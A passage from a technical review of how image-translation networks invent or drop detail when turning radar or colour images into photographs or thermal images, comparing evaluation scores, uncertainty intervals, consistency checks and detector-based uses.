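A gain of 0.060 dB lowers the squared error by about 1.4 per cent, and one of 0.33 dB by about 7 per cent. The images remain poor, since 11.36 dB corresponds to a typical error of 27 per cent of the brightness range. On the autumn images, the share of pix2pix's edge pixels that coincided with real ones rose only from 26.7 to 26.8 per cent. The share of real edge pixels that it reproduced fell from 30.4 to 29.4 per cent, so the filter removed some true edges along with false ones. The test counts an edge as wrong if it is one pixel out of place, so these low percentages do not mean that most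 of the edges were invented.

Choosing among pix2pix's five outputs barely helped because they were nearly identical, so the filter produced the whole gain. COP-GEN's outputs differed much more, and choosing the best one accounted for 0.26 dB of the 0.33 dB gain on the winter images.

Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. They set its five constants by hand, tested only one satellite pair at a resolution of 10 metres, and used a single summer scene. They could not test whether the method helps align radar images with photographs, because their software found almost no matching points. The filter can also only remove detail, so it cannot restore a road that the generator left out.

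Accurate edges are also weak evidence that the area between them is correct. *Bridging Modalities and Tasks* (2026) compares several radar translators and reports that CycleGAN and StegoGAN, another GAN trained without pairs, preserve strong edges but invent land cover, often vegetation. A false wood that exactly fills a real field could pass an edge check. The same kind of error occurs with thermal images. *StawGAN* (Sigillo, Grassucci and Comminiello, 2023) shows drone images in which PearlGAN coloured buildings green, apparently mistaking them for plants. Both reports of false vegetation are based on example pictures, so it is unknown how often the error occurs.

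### Uncertainty during training

OSCAR tries to prevent false detail during training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, argue that an ordinary loss pushes a diffusion model to reproduce every pixel equally, even where speckle hides the ground, and that this encourages invented detail. Their model therefore also predicts a confidence $c$ for each pixel. Leaving out its tuning constants, the loss is

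$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(\text{error})^2-\log c$$

Low confidence reduces the penalty for an error, but the second term stops the model from assigning low confidence everywhere. The loss is lowest when $c$ equals 2 divided by the squared error, so if the squared error in a speckled area is typically four times as large as elsewhere, the ideal confidence there is a quarter as high.

This may stop the model from fitting noise, but the model must still draw something in the uncertain areas, which are not marked in the finished photograph. A confidence map shown beside the photograph could be useful if areas of low confidence matched areas of false structure. Lee and colleagues show examples of such maps, taken from the middle of the denoising process, but do not test for this match.

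They report that OSCAR significantly reduces hallucinations. Their evidence is example pictures and general image scores, such as an FID of 56 on European satellite images, compared with 84 for the best rival. They did not count invented or missing structures. In their ablation, they removed other parts of the system but never the confidence term, so it cannot show whether modelling uncertainty helped. They also split the images into training and test sets at random, which can put neighbouring pieces of land in both. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this by keeping each scene entirely within one set.

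OSCAR also guides the generator with land-cover classes that a classifier predicts from the radar image. This helps when the predictions are right, but a wrong prediction may lead the generator to fill the image with convincing texture for the wrong kind of land.

### Aircraft and the stock photograph

You et al. trained a diffusion model to translate satellite radar images of individual aircraft into photographs. They had no photographs taken at the same time as the radar images, so they used 2,172 radar images and 2,583 unrelated photographs of 15 aircraft types, pairing images of the same type and rotating the photographs to match. In use, a detector first estimates the aircraft's type and direction from the radar image, and the generator receives these estimates along with the image.

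When the team withheld the estimates, the generator drew aircraft with plausible textures but, in selected examples, the wrong type, number of engines or wing position. An analyst who identified an aircraft by its number of engines would be relying on a detail the generator had made up.

You and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. It takes a real photograph of the detected type from the training set and rotates it to the detected direction. On 99 test images, a second detector then judged which type each picture showed:

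| Method | Correct type | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 55 of 99 | 247 |
| The team's diffusion model | 73 of 99 | 141 |
| Rotated stock photograph | 79 of 99 | 118 |

The stock photograph did better on both measures, although a difference of six aircraft could be due to chance. Its good FID is unsurprising, since it is a real photograph. An analyst who knows that it is a stock picture will also not mistake its markings for those of the aircraft on the runway. The original detector had identified the type correctly in 82 of the 99 radar images, so giving the analyst the detector's answer in words would have been slightly more accurate than either picture.

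You et al. accept some loss of accuracy because their generator can also draw aircraft types it was not trained on, and they show convincing examples of the Boeing 747 and 777. A collection of stock photographs cannot help with a type it does not contain. But an analyst would also find a wrong engine count hardest to notice on an unfamiliar aircraft.

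## How can invented detail be detected?

An analyst could catch a wrong engine count by comparing the generated picture with a real photograph of the same aircraft. Researchers can make this comparison when they test a generator, because they keep some pairs of images out of training. Once the generator is in use, users normally have no such photograph, which is why they need the generator. They have to look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between several outputs or a mismatch between the output and the input.

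### Scores for whole images

Papers on image translation mostly rely on four scores. Two have not yet been introduced in this report, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS).

| Score | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | The pixel values of the generated and true images, through the average squared error | Whether the error is spread thinly or falls on one object |
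| SSIM (higher is better) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, averaged over the image | Small objects, which affect few windows |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | The internal values of an object-recognition network for the two images | Small objects, and false detail with a believable texture |
| FID (lower is better) | The overall statistics of a set of generated images and a set of real ones | Whether any image matches its own scene |

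Jin and colleagues point out that PSNR, LPIPS and FID do not directly measure whether visible details match the true image. They report these scores as context and also ask people to judge how faithful the images are.

Erasing a person from an image can have little effect on PSNR. If every pixel in a generated 640 × 512 thermal frame is wrong by 20 grey levels out of 255, the PSNR is 22.11 dB. If the generator also replaces a pedestrian, 12 pixels wide and 30 high, with pavement that is 100 levels darker, the error at those 360 pixels rises from 20 to 100 levels. They make up only 0.11 per cent of the frame, so PSNR falls to 22.00 dB. Raising the error from 20 to 21 levels everywhere would lower PSNR by 0.42 dB, almost four times as much. If one test image in a hundred lost a pedestrian like this, the average PSNR would fall by about 0.001 dB.

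Within the pedestrian's rectangle, PSNR would be 8.1 dB, low enough that nobody would overlook the error. Iagaru and colleagues restrict their error measures to a region of interest for this reason. But somebody has to choose the regions, and rectangles drawn around real people will not cover a person the generator adds to an empty road.

### HalluGen's test of the scores

*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) shows examples from industrial inspection and brain scanning in which images with invented detail scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than slightly blurred but correct ones.

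To test the scores on more than a few examples, the team needed images with the invented parts marked. Two experts marked patches in 50 images, but they agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kim and colleagues take 0.60 as the accepted minimum. If chance would produce 80 per cent agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.30 would mean 86 per cent agreement.

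Kim and colleagues used a diffusion model to create false detail on purpose. They degraded 1,450 brain MRI slices and restored each in three versions. One was an ordinary restoration. In the other two, the program pushed the model away from the right answer inside one to three small patches. The patches contradicted the degraded input in one version and still fitted it in the other. The program chose the patches, so nobody had to mark them. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from ordinary restorations were right 50.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

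The table shows how well several scores separated images with invented detail from those without. Each number is the chance that a random image with invented detail scores worse than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column covers 300 hand-labelled outputs from real restoration programs.

| Score | False detail contradicts the input | False detail fits the input | Real outputs |
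|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The 0.21 for MS-SSIM means that images with invented detail usually scored better than those without. Kim and colleagues blame uniform averaging for MS-SSIM's weakness, but averaging alone should give a value near 0.5.

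SHAFE is the team's own score. It compares the two images patch by patch, using the internal values of a network such as DINOv3, and gives the worst patches the most weight. If $\delta_i$ is the difference at patch $i$, the score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the worst patches. Suppose 99 patches differ by 0.1 and one differs by 0.9. The plain average is 0.108, hardly more than if all the patches were fine. With $\tau=0.1$, the weighted score is 0.87.

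The test may favour SHAFE, because the program that made the false detail also used networks such as DINOv3 to push patches away from the truth. Kim and colleagues do not list ResNet50, an older network, among those used for that step. With ResNet50, SHAFE did about as well on the artificial errors but no better than PSNR on the real outputs. The DINOv3 version did much better on real outputs, but at its best threshold it still missed 30 per cent of the images with invented detail and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of those without.

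### A language model as the judge

The *Hallucination Score*, from July 2025, uses GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, to rate hallucinations in enlarged photographs. GPT-4o receives the low-resolution photograph, the enlarged version and the true image, and returns a score from 1 (significant hallucinations) to 5 (none) with a short explanation.

Eleven people marked 276 enlarged photographs on the same scale. GPT-4o's marks agreed only moderately with the people's average, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), but they were about as close to that average as an individual person's marks were. On a larger set of 12,000 images, GPT-4o's marks had correlations of 0.25 with squared error, 0.17 with LPIPS and −0.22 with sharpness, so sharper images tended to get worse marks. Ordinary enlargement without a neural network got an average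 mark of 4.67 despite its blur, while three diffusion-based programs got between 2.5 and 3.4.

The language model would probably deduct few marks for an engine wrongly shown as warm, because such an engine does not look out of place. Different instructions could ask about heat, and newer models might judge it better. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *CHEM*, which is that the language model's own hallucinations may affect the marks.

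### Counting objects and measuring temperature

For a driver or firefighter, the number of people that a generator adds or removes matters more than the average pixel error. Li and colleagues describe a similar count for sharpened images of galaxies. Software finds the objects in the sharpened and true images, and a sharpened object counts as a hallucination if there is no true object within five pixels of it. The count depends on that software and does not measure an object's shape or texture.

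The same method would work for thermal street scenes. Suppose a detector finds 500 pedestrians in the true images and 480 in the generated ones, and 450 appear in both. The generator has removed 50 people and added 30. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of 20 and hide most of the errors. The detector makes mistakes too, so researchers should first test it on real thermal images that people have labelled.

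Counting detected objects can overlook invented fragments. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li and colleagues note that an invented car may appear as only a headlight, which a detector trained to find whole cars can miss. Their method uses labels for individual pixels, which can reveal such fragments.

A count also cannot show whether a parked car has the right temperature. With radiometric images, researchers can measure the error in degrees, but they should measure it for each object. If a bonnet fills 0.5 per cent of the frame and the generator makes it 30 °C too warm, the average error for the whole frame rises by at most 0.15 °C. The wildfire study by Marinaccio and Afghah came closer to a useful measure by reporting how many fire pixels were within 25 °C of the recorded temperature.

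### Comparing several outputs

If there is no true image to compare against, one option is to run a diffusion or flow model several times on the same photograph and calculate how much each pixel varies. An ideal model's outputs for the bonnet with a 40 per cent chance of being hot have a standard deviation of 0.34 on the brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its outputs hardly vary for a wall whose brightness is clear from the photograph. A map of this variation, shown beside the image, would show that the bonnet's brightness is a guess.

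With other networks, researchers often leave dropout on after training and use the variation between runs to estimate uncertainty. In pix2pix, this estimate is far too low, because the L1 loss trains the generator to produce nearly the same image despite dropout. Ten runs might all show a cold car bonnet, and the map of this variation would suggest certainty even though the photograph doesn't show the bonnet's temperature.

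Training several generators separately would not solve this, because each would learn the same median from the same cars and draw the bonnet cold. A generator trained on images from a taxi rank might disagree with one trained on images from a long-stay car park, which would be a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence if the generators' training data share a bias.

The outputs of diffusion models can also vary too little, but researchers can test for this before a model is used. Of the bonnets that are cold in nine out of ten outputs, about 90 per cent should be cold in the true images. If only 70 per cent are, the outputs vary too little.

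### Intervals with a guarantee

In *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022), Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues note that neither dropout nor groups of networks offer a guarantee when data is limited. Their method predicts an interval for each pixel and guarantees how often the intervals contain the true value. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses the errors on one set of examples to set intervals for new ones.

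A network first learns a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. In the version that worked best, it learns the limits with a quantile loss. For a limit $r$ and a true value $y$, the loss is

$$\ell_q(r,y)=\begin{cases}q\,(y-r)&\text{if }y>r\\(1-q)\,(r-y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The upper limit uses $q=0.95$, so setting it too low is penalised 19 times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount. The lower limit uses $q=0.05$, which reverses the penalties. For the bonnet that is hot in 40 per cent of cases, the best limits are 0.2 and 0.9. Pix2pix would draw the bonnet cold, whereas this interval shows that it could be hot or cold.

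The learned limits may be too narrow, so the program tests them on $n$ calibration images, which have true images but played no part in training. It multiplies the widths of all the intervals by the same number $\lambda$ and looks for the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

Here $L_i$ is the share of pixels in image $i$ whose true value lies outside the interval. The square root is a safety margin in case the calibration images are unusually easy. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 images, the margin is 0.034, so the program widens the intervals until at most 6.6 per cent of the calibration pixels lie outside. Unless the calibration images were an unlucky sample (a chance of at most 10 per cent), the intervals are then guaranteed to contain at least 90 per cent of the true pixel values on average in new images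 of the same kind.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of white blood cells, accelerated MRI scans of knees and enlarged electron-microscope images of a fly's brain. In one knee scan, the network invented a structure where the intervals were wide. In the fly images, every fourth pixel had an interval of zero width because the input contained its exact value. These examples suggest that the intervals can be narrow where the input determines the output and wide where it does not, but they do not show how often wide intervals reveal invented structures.

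The guarantee holds on average across pixels, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the intervals can satisfy it while missing the most difficult pixels every time. The pedestrian in the earlier example covers 0.11 per cent of the frame, so the intervals could miss every pixel of the person and still cover 99.89 per cent of the frame. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore sort pixels into four groups by interval width and check the error rate in each. *QUTCC* (2025) addresses a related weakness, the fixed calibration of earlier methods, by adapting the calibration to different parts of the image.

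Intervals for single pixels also do not account for shapes and textures. CHEM therefore sets intervals for wavelet or shearlet features, which describe patterns at different positions, sizes and directions. It then measures how far the true features fall outside those intervals. This requires true images, so CHEM can help researchers choose a generator but cannot check a new output. Li and colleagues found that generators with similar accuracy could differ in how much they hallucinated, which is a reason to measure both accuracy and hallucination.

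Calibrated intervals are reliable only if new images resemble the calibration images, and this is the most serious limit for translation between sensors. Suppose a team calibrates its intervals at a long-stay car park where only 3 per cent of the bonnets are hot. The upper limit can then stay at the cold value, and the interval is right for 97 bonnets out of 100. At a taxi rank where 60 per cent are hot, the same interval is right for only 40. The photographs may look the same in both places, so the output would not reveal the failure. To recalibrate, the team would have to take a thermal camera to the taxi rank. Calibration on training fires likewise provides no guarantee for a burning house with different furniture and smoke.

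### Checking the output against the input

Another method is to check whether the output could have produced the measurement. For example, someone who has enlarged a photograph can shrink the result and compare it with the original. SAR-TopoGuard similarly compares edges with the radar image. A clear mismatch reveals an error, but a match does not prove that the details are true, because many large images shrink to the same small one.

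Kim and colleagues trained a small network to detect invented detail from the input and output, without the true image, and found that false detail was harder to detect when it fitted the input. On the scale used in the earlier table, the network scored 0.91 when the detail contradicted the input and 0.77 when it fitted. It scored 0.73 on real outputs.

Iagaru and colleagues offer two procedures for detecting invented details that fit the input. They tried them on Sentinel-2 satellite images whose resolution was being increased from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels.

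One procedure searches a dataset, without using the generator, for every large image that would produce the new small image, allowing for noise. It then shows a person the two that differ most, and no single answer can match both. If the search finds no matching images, the procedure gives no result.

Iagaru and colleagues had only 179 pairs of satellite images, too few to expect whole images to match, so they cut them into more than 160,000 squares. Each square was 40 metres wide, with 64 numbers in the small version and 1,024 in the large one. For many squares, the search found more than one large version that fit the small one. In one case, a square in the middle of a forest could contain farmland, which is unlikely but consistent with the small image. Among more than 16,500 MRI brain slices, the search found no two with measurements close enough to count as the same.

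The pasting procedure tests a particular detail, such as a building in the enlarged image. The user picks an alternative from another image, perhaps a patch of empty ground. The program calculates the change needed to replace the building, removes the part that would show up in the small image, and pastes in the rest with smoothed edges.

Suppose shrinking an image replaces each pair of pixels with their average, so 10 and 30 become 20. If the user wants to raise the first pixel by 20, the program splits this change into two parts. One part raises both pixels by 10, which would change the average. The other raises the first pixel by 10 and lowers the second by 10, which keeps the average at 20. The program applies only the part that preserves the average, so both pixels become 20.

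If the result looks realistic and shows something different, the user cannot tell from the small image which version is true. If the pasted change has become a blur, the original detail must have left a trace in the small image.

In one satellite scene, Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition. The result looked realistic, so no generator could determine the buildings' condition from the small image alone. In another scene they tried to remove a group of houses, but the procedure only blurred them, so a user can trust a consistent generator about those houses. They also pasted a cyst from one brain scan into another while leaving the accelerated MRI measurement almost unchanged. A U-Net's reconstruction did not show the cyst, so a similar real cyst could go unnoticed.

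The pasting procedure works only if the measurement process is known and linear (measuring the sum of two images gives the sum of their separate measurements). Shrinking an image meets both conditions, but colour-to-thermal translation does not, because no known function turns a thermal image back into the photograph. The program therefore cannot check the output against the photograph or calculate which changes in heat the colour camera would miss.

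Paired data alone can still be used to find scenes that look alike in photographs but differ in thermal images. For a parked car, a program could find the 50 most similar bonnets in the training photographs and look up their true thermal images. If 20 were hot and 30 cold, the user would know that the photograph is not enough to tell whether this car's bonnet is hot. The user would have to decide how similar two photographs must be, since a change of exposure can alter every pixel without affecting the bonnet's temperature.

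### Why a round trip is not enough

CycleGAN seems to supply the missing function, because it trains a second generator to turn the thermal image back into a photograph. If that photograph matches the original, the thermal image might appear to have passed a check.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed why it is misleading to check a translation by reversing it and comparing the result with the original. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then translated a new photograph into a map and back. The returned photograph was nearly identical to the original. It reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey on the map.

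When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. The first generator had encoded information about the photograph there, and the second had learned to decode it. Adding random noise of about 3 grey levels out of 256 to the map, too faint for a viewer to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. They could also add a faint signal to an unrelated map and make the second generator return almost any photograph they chose.

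Translation from colour to thermal creates the same incentive. The second generator has to restore paint colours that a thermal image does not normally show, and the first can encode them in faint variations of brightness. If the colours come back correctly every time, this is a sign that the thermal image contains hidden information, and it does not show that the heat values are accurate.

A filter can remove much of the hidden signal. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used one on CycleGAN's images of cell nuclei and reported that networks trained on the filtered images were better at outlining nuclei. But even without a hidden signal, the round trip would test only whether the second generator can recover the photograph. Since the photograph is the same whether the engine is hot or cold, recovering it wouldn't show whether the translated image has the engine's temperature right.

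A generated thermal image could be checked against measurements from a cheap thermal sensor. An array of 80 × 62 pixels, like the 10-dollar one in the fall-detection project, could record the same scene as the colour camera. A program could then shrink a generated image of 640 × 496 pixels to the sensor's size and compare the two, as in photo enlargement. After careful alignment, each sensor pixel would cover a block of 8 × 8 generated pixels. The pedestrian from the PSNR example would cover the area of five to six sensor pixels, which is probably enough to show whether the generator had left the person out.

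## Which uses of a translated image are defensible?

Even a 10-dollar thermal sensor measures the scene, whereas a generator only processes an existing image. A translated image is therefore easiest to defend where nobody needs it to supply new facts about the scene.

### What processing can and cannot add

Let $s$ be the fact of interest, such as whether a parked car's engine is hot, $x$ the photograph and $\hat{y}$ the generated thermal image. After training, the generator computes $\hat{y}$ from $x$, perhaps with some random numbers that have nothing to do with the car. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

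$$I(s;\hat{y})\le I(s;x)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) draws the consequence for computer vision, which is that an ideal classifier gains nothing from pre-processing an image.

Anything else in the generated image comes from the training data, which can show how often similar cars had hot bonnets but not whether this one does.

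The argument assumes that the training images do not include the scene being translated. A generator trained on thermal recordings from one fixed security camera could learn where a hot pipe runs behind a wall and draw it correctly from a photograph that shows only the wall. But it would still draw the pipe as hot after the boiler failed.

An obvious reply is that real classifiers are not ideal. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing can help a classifier that has learned from a limited number of examples. Their classifier sorts points with $d$ coordinates into two classes, each scattered around its own centre. It estimates the two centres by averaging $N$ labelled examples of each class, then assigns a new point to the nearer centre. If $S$ measures how far apart the centres are compared with the scatter, the share of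 errors is approximately

$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $t$. The processing step discards directions that contain only noise. This reduces $d$ without moving the centres closer together, and a program can learn which directions to discard from unlabelled examples. For $S=2.25$, the formula gives these error rates:

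| Labelled examples per class | All 2,000 coordinates | Reduced to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Processing helps most in the first row, where labelled examples are scarce, and the benefit disappears as their number grows. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern when they removed noise from small photographs before classifying them with a standard neural network.

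They deliberately exclude classifiers trained on one kind of image and used on another, because they consider it trivial that processing can help there. Translation between sensors is usually such a case. A detector trained on many photographs may do better with a photograph-like image than with a raw thermal one, and so may a person. The translation then makes information in the thermal image easier to use, although it can also destroy some of it.

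### Making training data

Generated training data is the easiest use to defend, because nobody relies on any single image and a test on real images shows whether the whole set helped. In the TNO study, for example, Eker and colleagues trained their translators and a baseline vehicle detector on three drone datasets and kept two others to represent new places. Kust4K resembles the training datasets, while VTUAV differs more because its drones flew only 5 to 20 metres above the ground.

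The translators never received infrared images from the two new places. The team translated colour photographs from there, kept the vehicle labels, and added the results to the detector's training set. It trained each version of the detector three times and averaged the scores on real infrared images:

| Added to the detector's training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
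| The colour photographs themselves | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Greyscale copies | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Pix2pixHD translations | 56.3 | 32.0 |
| FLUX-LoRA translations | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| FLUX with ControlNet | 54.8 | 38.6 |
| Stable Diffusion with ControlNet | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, three styles | 59.3 | 40.6 |
| Greyscale copies and Stable Diffusion | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Greyscale copies and Stable Diffusion, three styles | 61.2 | 41.6 |
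| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are large image generators pretrained on other pictures. ControlNet is an added network that makes their output follow the photograph's layout. FLUX-LoRA adapts an image-editing model by training a small set of extra parameters. For the "three styles" versions, the team translated each photograph three times, imitating a different training dataset each time.

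Greyscale conversion, which needs no training, beat pix2pixHD, the only conditional GAN in the comparison, by 3.0 points on Kust4K and 1.7 on VTUAV. The VTUAV gap is uncertain because the greyscale score there had a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the GAN's translations were worth the effort. Eker and colleagues write in their abstract that synthetic infrared consistently improves on colour and greyscale baselines, but their table supports this only for some of the diffusion models.

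Greyscale copies of photographs worked even though they contain no measurement of heat. Eker and colleagues point out that the detector had already learned what vehicles look like in infrared from the three original datasets. It lacked examples of the new viewpoints, backgrounds and vehicle sizes, which the greyscale copies supplied. The translators had learned about infrared from the same three datasets, so they could add little else. The team also inverted images at random during training, which probably made the detector less sensitive to whether a vehicle was brighter or darker than the road. That would make greyscale copies more useful.

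On VTUAV, the better diffusion models improved on greyscale. Stable Diffusion beat it by 3.6 points with one translation per photograph and by 6.9 with three styles. Combining greyscale and diffusion worked best, recovering about 70 per cent of the benefit of real infrared on Kust4K and 60 per cent on VTUAV.

Adding FLUX-LoRA images to the training data made the detector worse than adding nothing. FLUX-LoRA sometimes moved vehicles, so the labels copied from the photograph marked the wrong places. Its images did not necessarily look bad; in one dim street scene, Eker and colleagues thought it kept dark vehicles visible particularly well. They could detect the fault from the score because they had real infrared images to test on, and for VTUAV 549 were enough. A team with no real images from the target sensor could have trained on the FLUX-LoRA images without noticing the fault.

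Greyscale copies should be a standard comparison in such studies, but many omit them. When Zhang and colleagues tested SC-Diff, they translated 3,475 street photographs and added them to the training sets of four detectors, nearly doubling the number of training images for M³FD. The detectors' average score on real infrared images rose from 22.1 to 26.0 on M³FD and from 36.0 to 37.6 on FLIR. Some of the gain may have come from training on more streets, cars and people, but the study lacked the greyscale comparison needed to measure how much.

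In a 2019 test, adding 100 rendered images to 10 real ones improved accuracy about as much as adding 10 more real images. For *Improved visible to IR image transformation using synthetic data augmentation*, Yun, Yu and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory rendered matching colour and infrared scenes with a military video game and used them to train a CycleGAN. Training with 10 real and 100 rendered images gave almost the same accuracy as training with 20 real images. With 10 real and 10 rendered images, the result was only half as accurate as with 20 real ones.

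The exchange rate comes from very small training sets and one game's simulation of infrared, so it may not carry over to other projects. The team also trained a translator in this experiment, not a detector. Another of their results is probably more general. A translator trained on 149 real pairs from a car park had an average pixel error of 3.29 per cent on images from the same place and day, but 12.8 per cent in other conditions. Adding 198 rendered images reduced the error on other days and in other places, but increased it on the original day.

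### Translating for a detector

A translated image can also be an intermediate step in detection that no person sees. *HalluciDet* (Medeiros, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2023) trains a U-Net to turn thermal images into pictures that a frozen detector, already trained on colour photographs, can use. The U-Net is trained without a discriminator or a real photograph to match. Its loss is the detector's error in finding and outlining labelled people, so the pictures need not look realistic.

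The alternative is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the detector itself on labelled thermal images. The scores below, out of 100, are for finding people in real thermal images from the LLVIP and FLIR datasets:

| Detector | Dataset | Not adapted | Fine-tuned | HalluciDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | LLVIP | 71.5 | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| FCOS | LLVIP | 47.1 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| RetinaNet | LLVIP | 50.6 | 76.3 | 56.8 |
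| Faster R-CNN | FLIR | 55.9 | 61.5 | 70.9 |
| FCOS | FLIR | 38.5 | 42.2 | 49.2 |
| RetinaNet | FLIR | 44.1 | 47.9 | 49.0 |

HalluciDet clearly beat fine-tuning with Faster R-CNN, and on LLVIP it matched fine-tuning with only 30 per cent of the training images. It did far worse with RetinaNet on LLVIP, where the images it produced lacked the detail needed to find people. A team would have to test both methods with its own detector before choosing between them.

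Medeiros and colleagues also tried translations designed to look realistic. In a version of the LLVIP test with simpler training, Faster R-CNN scored 38.9 on CycleGAN's images, 71.8 on thermal images with inverted brightness, and 88.3 on HalluciDet's images. Noise in CycleGAN's images caused many false detections. The comparison with HalluciDet is a little unfair to CycleGAN, which did not use the labels marking people in thermal images. But inversion did not use them either, and it still beat CycleGAN, just as a trivial pixel operation beat a GAN in the drone study.

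The same group's next method, ModTr, uses a released detector without changing it. In *Modality Translation for Object Detection Adaptation Without Forgetting Prior Knowledge*, Medeiros, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2024) train a network to produce a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel and colour channel, then multiply the thermal image by these weights. A thermal pixel with a brightness of 200 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 20. On a stricter score than the one in the table, ModTr scored about 6 to 8 points higher than fine-tuning on FLIR with all three detectors, and roughly the same on LLVIP.

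ModTr also preserves the detector's ability to work on ordinary photographs. When the team fine-tuned a single detector on both thermal datasets, its score on ordinary photographs fell from between 35 and 40 to below 1. With ModTr, a car could use one detector for colour images by day and thermal images by night.

ModTr's translated images are unsuitable for people to view, because ModTr blurs or removes objects outside the classes it was trained to find. If a carmaker showed these images to a driver, a deer or a fallen tree on the road could be missing from them. The detector's published scores would not measure this loss, since they count only the labelled classes.

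Later work suggests that translation does not generally beat retraining. In *Visual Modality Prompt for Adapting Vision-Language Object Detectors*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to detectors that search for whatever object the user names. On LLVIP, the detector YOLO-World scored 53.2 without adaptation, 62.9 with a learned change to the input and 67.7 with full fine-tuning. Changing the input scored about five points lower than fine-tuning but left the detector's general knowledge intact, so it may be the better choice for someone who needs that knowledge for other tasks.

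A safer design keeps the original thermal image as a second input, so the translation cannot delete anything. *Borrow from Anywhere* (Devaguptapu, Akolekar and colleagues, 2019) gave a detector both the thermal image and a colour version generated from it. The detector's FLIR score rose from 54.0 to 61.5, and it still reached 57.3 with a quarter of the thermal training images. Part of the gain may have come from the extra network that processed the colour version, because that network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

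Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Illumination-Aware Hallucination-Based Domain Adaptation for Thermal Pedestrian Detection*, checked for this. Their detector skips the picture and predicts from the thermal image the internal values that a colour photograph would have produced. When they kept the extra network but stopped training it to imitate those values, most of the benefit disappeared. They also compared the method with a real colour camera on the KAIST dataset:

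| Input to the detector | Average share of pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| Thermal image | 31.1% |
| Thermal image and predicted colour features | 23.5% |
| Thermal image and real colour photograph | 17.8% |

Predicted features closed a little over half of the gap. They helped the detector make better use of the thermal image, while the real camera also added new measurements. A developer who reports only the first two rows would show that the method works, but not how much performance is lost without the real camera.

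All these systems are defensible as detectors if their developers test them on real thermal images from the places where they will be used. The intermediate picture doesn't have to be accurate as long as nobody treats it as a record of the scene.

### What an alarm would have to prove

A detector's usual scores are not enough to judge it as an alarm. Xie and colleagues define the miss rate as the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, and they count false detections per image. The percentages above are averages over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image. Even the strictest setting would produce 18 false detections a minute in video at 30 frames per second. Many would be repeated detections of the same object, such as a lamp post, but a driver would still soon switch the alarm off.

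A safety claim should therefore be based on counts of events, such as one encounter with one pedestrian for a car, or one fire for a fire alarm. Testers need recordings from the real target sensor, or another direct measurement, to determine what happened in each event.

Suppose an alarm misses nothing in $n$ independent events. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that still gives a perfect run at least 5 per cent of the time is

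$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the miss rate with 95 per cent confidence:

| Independent events without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

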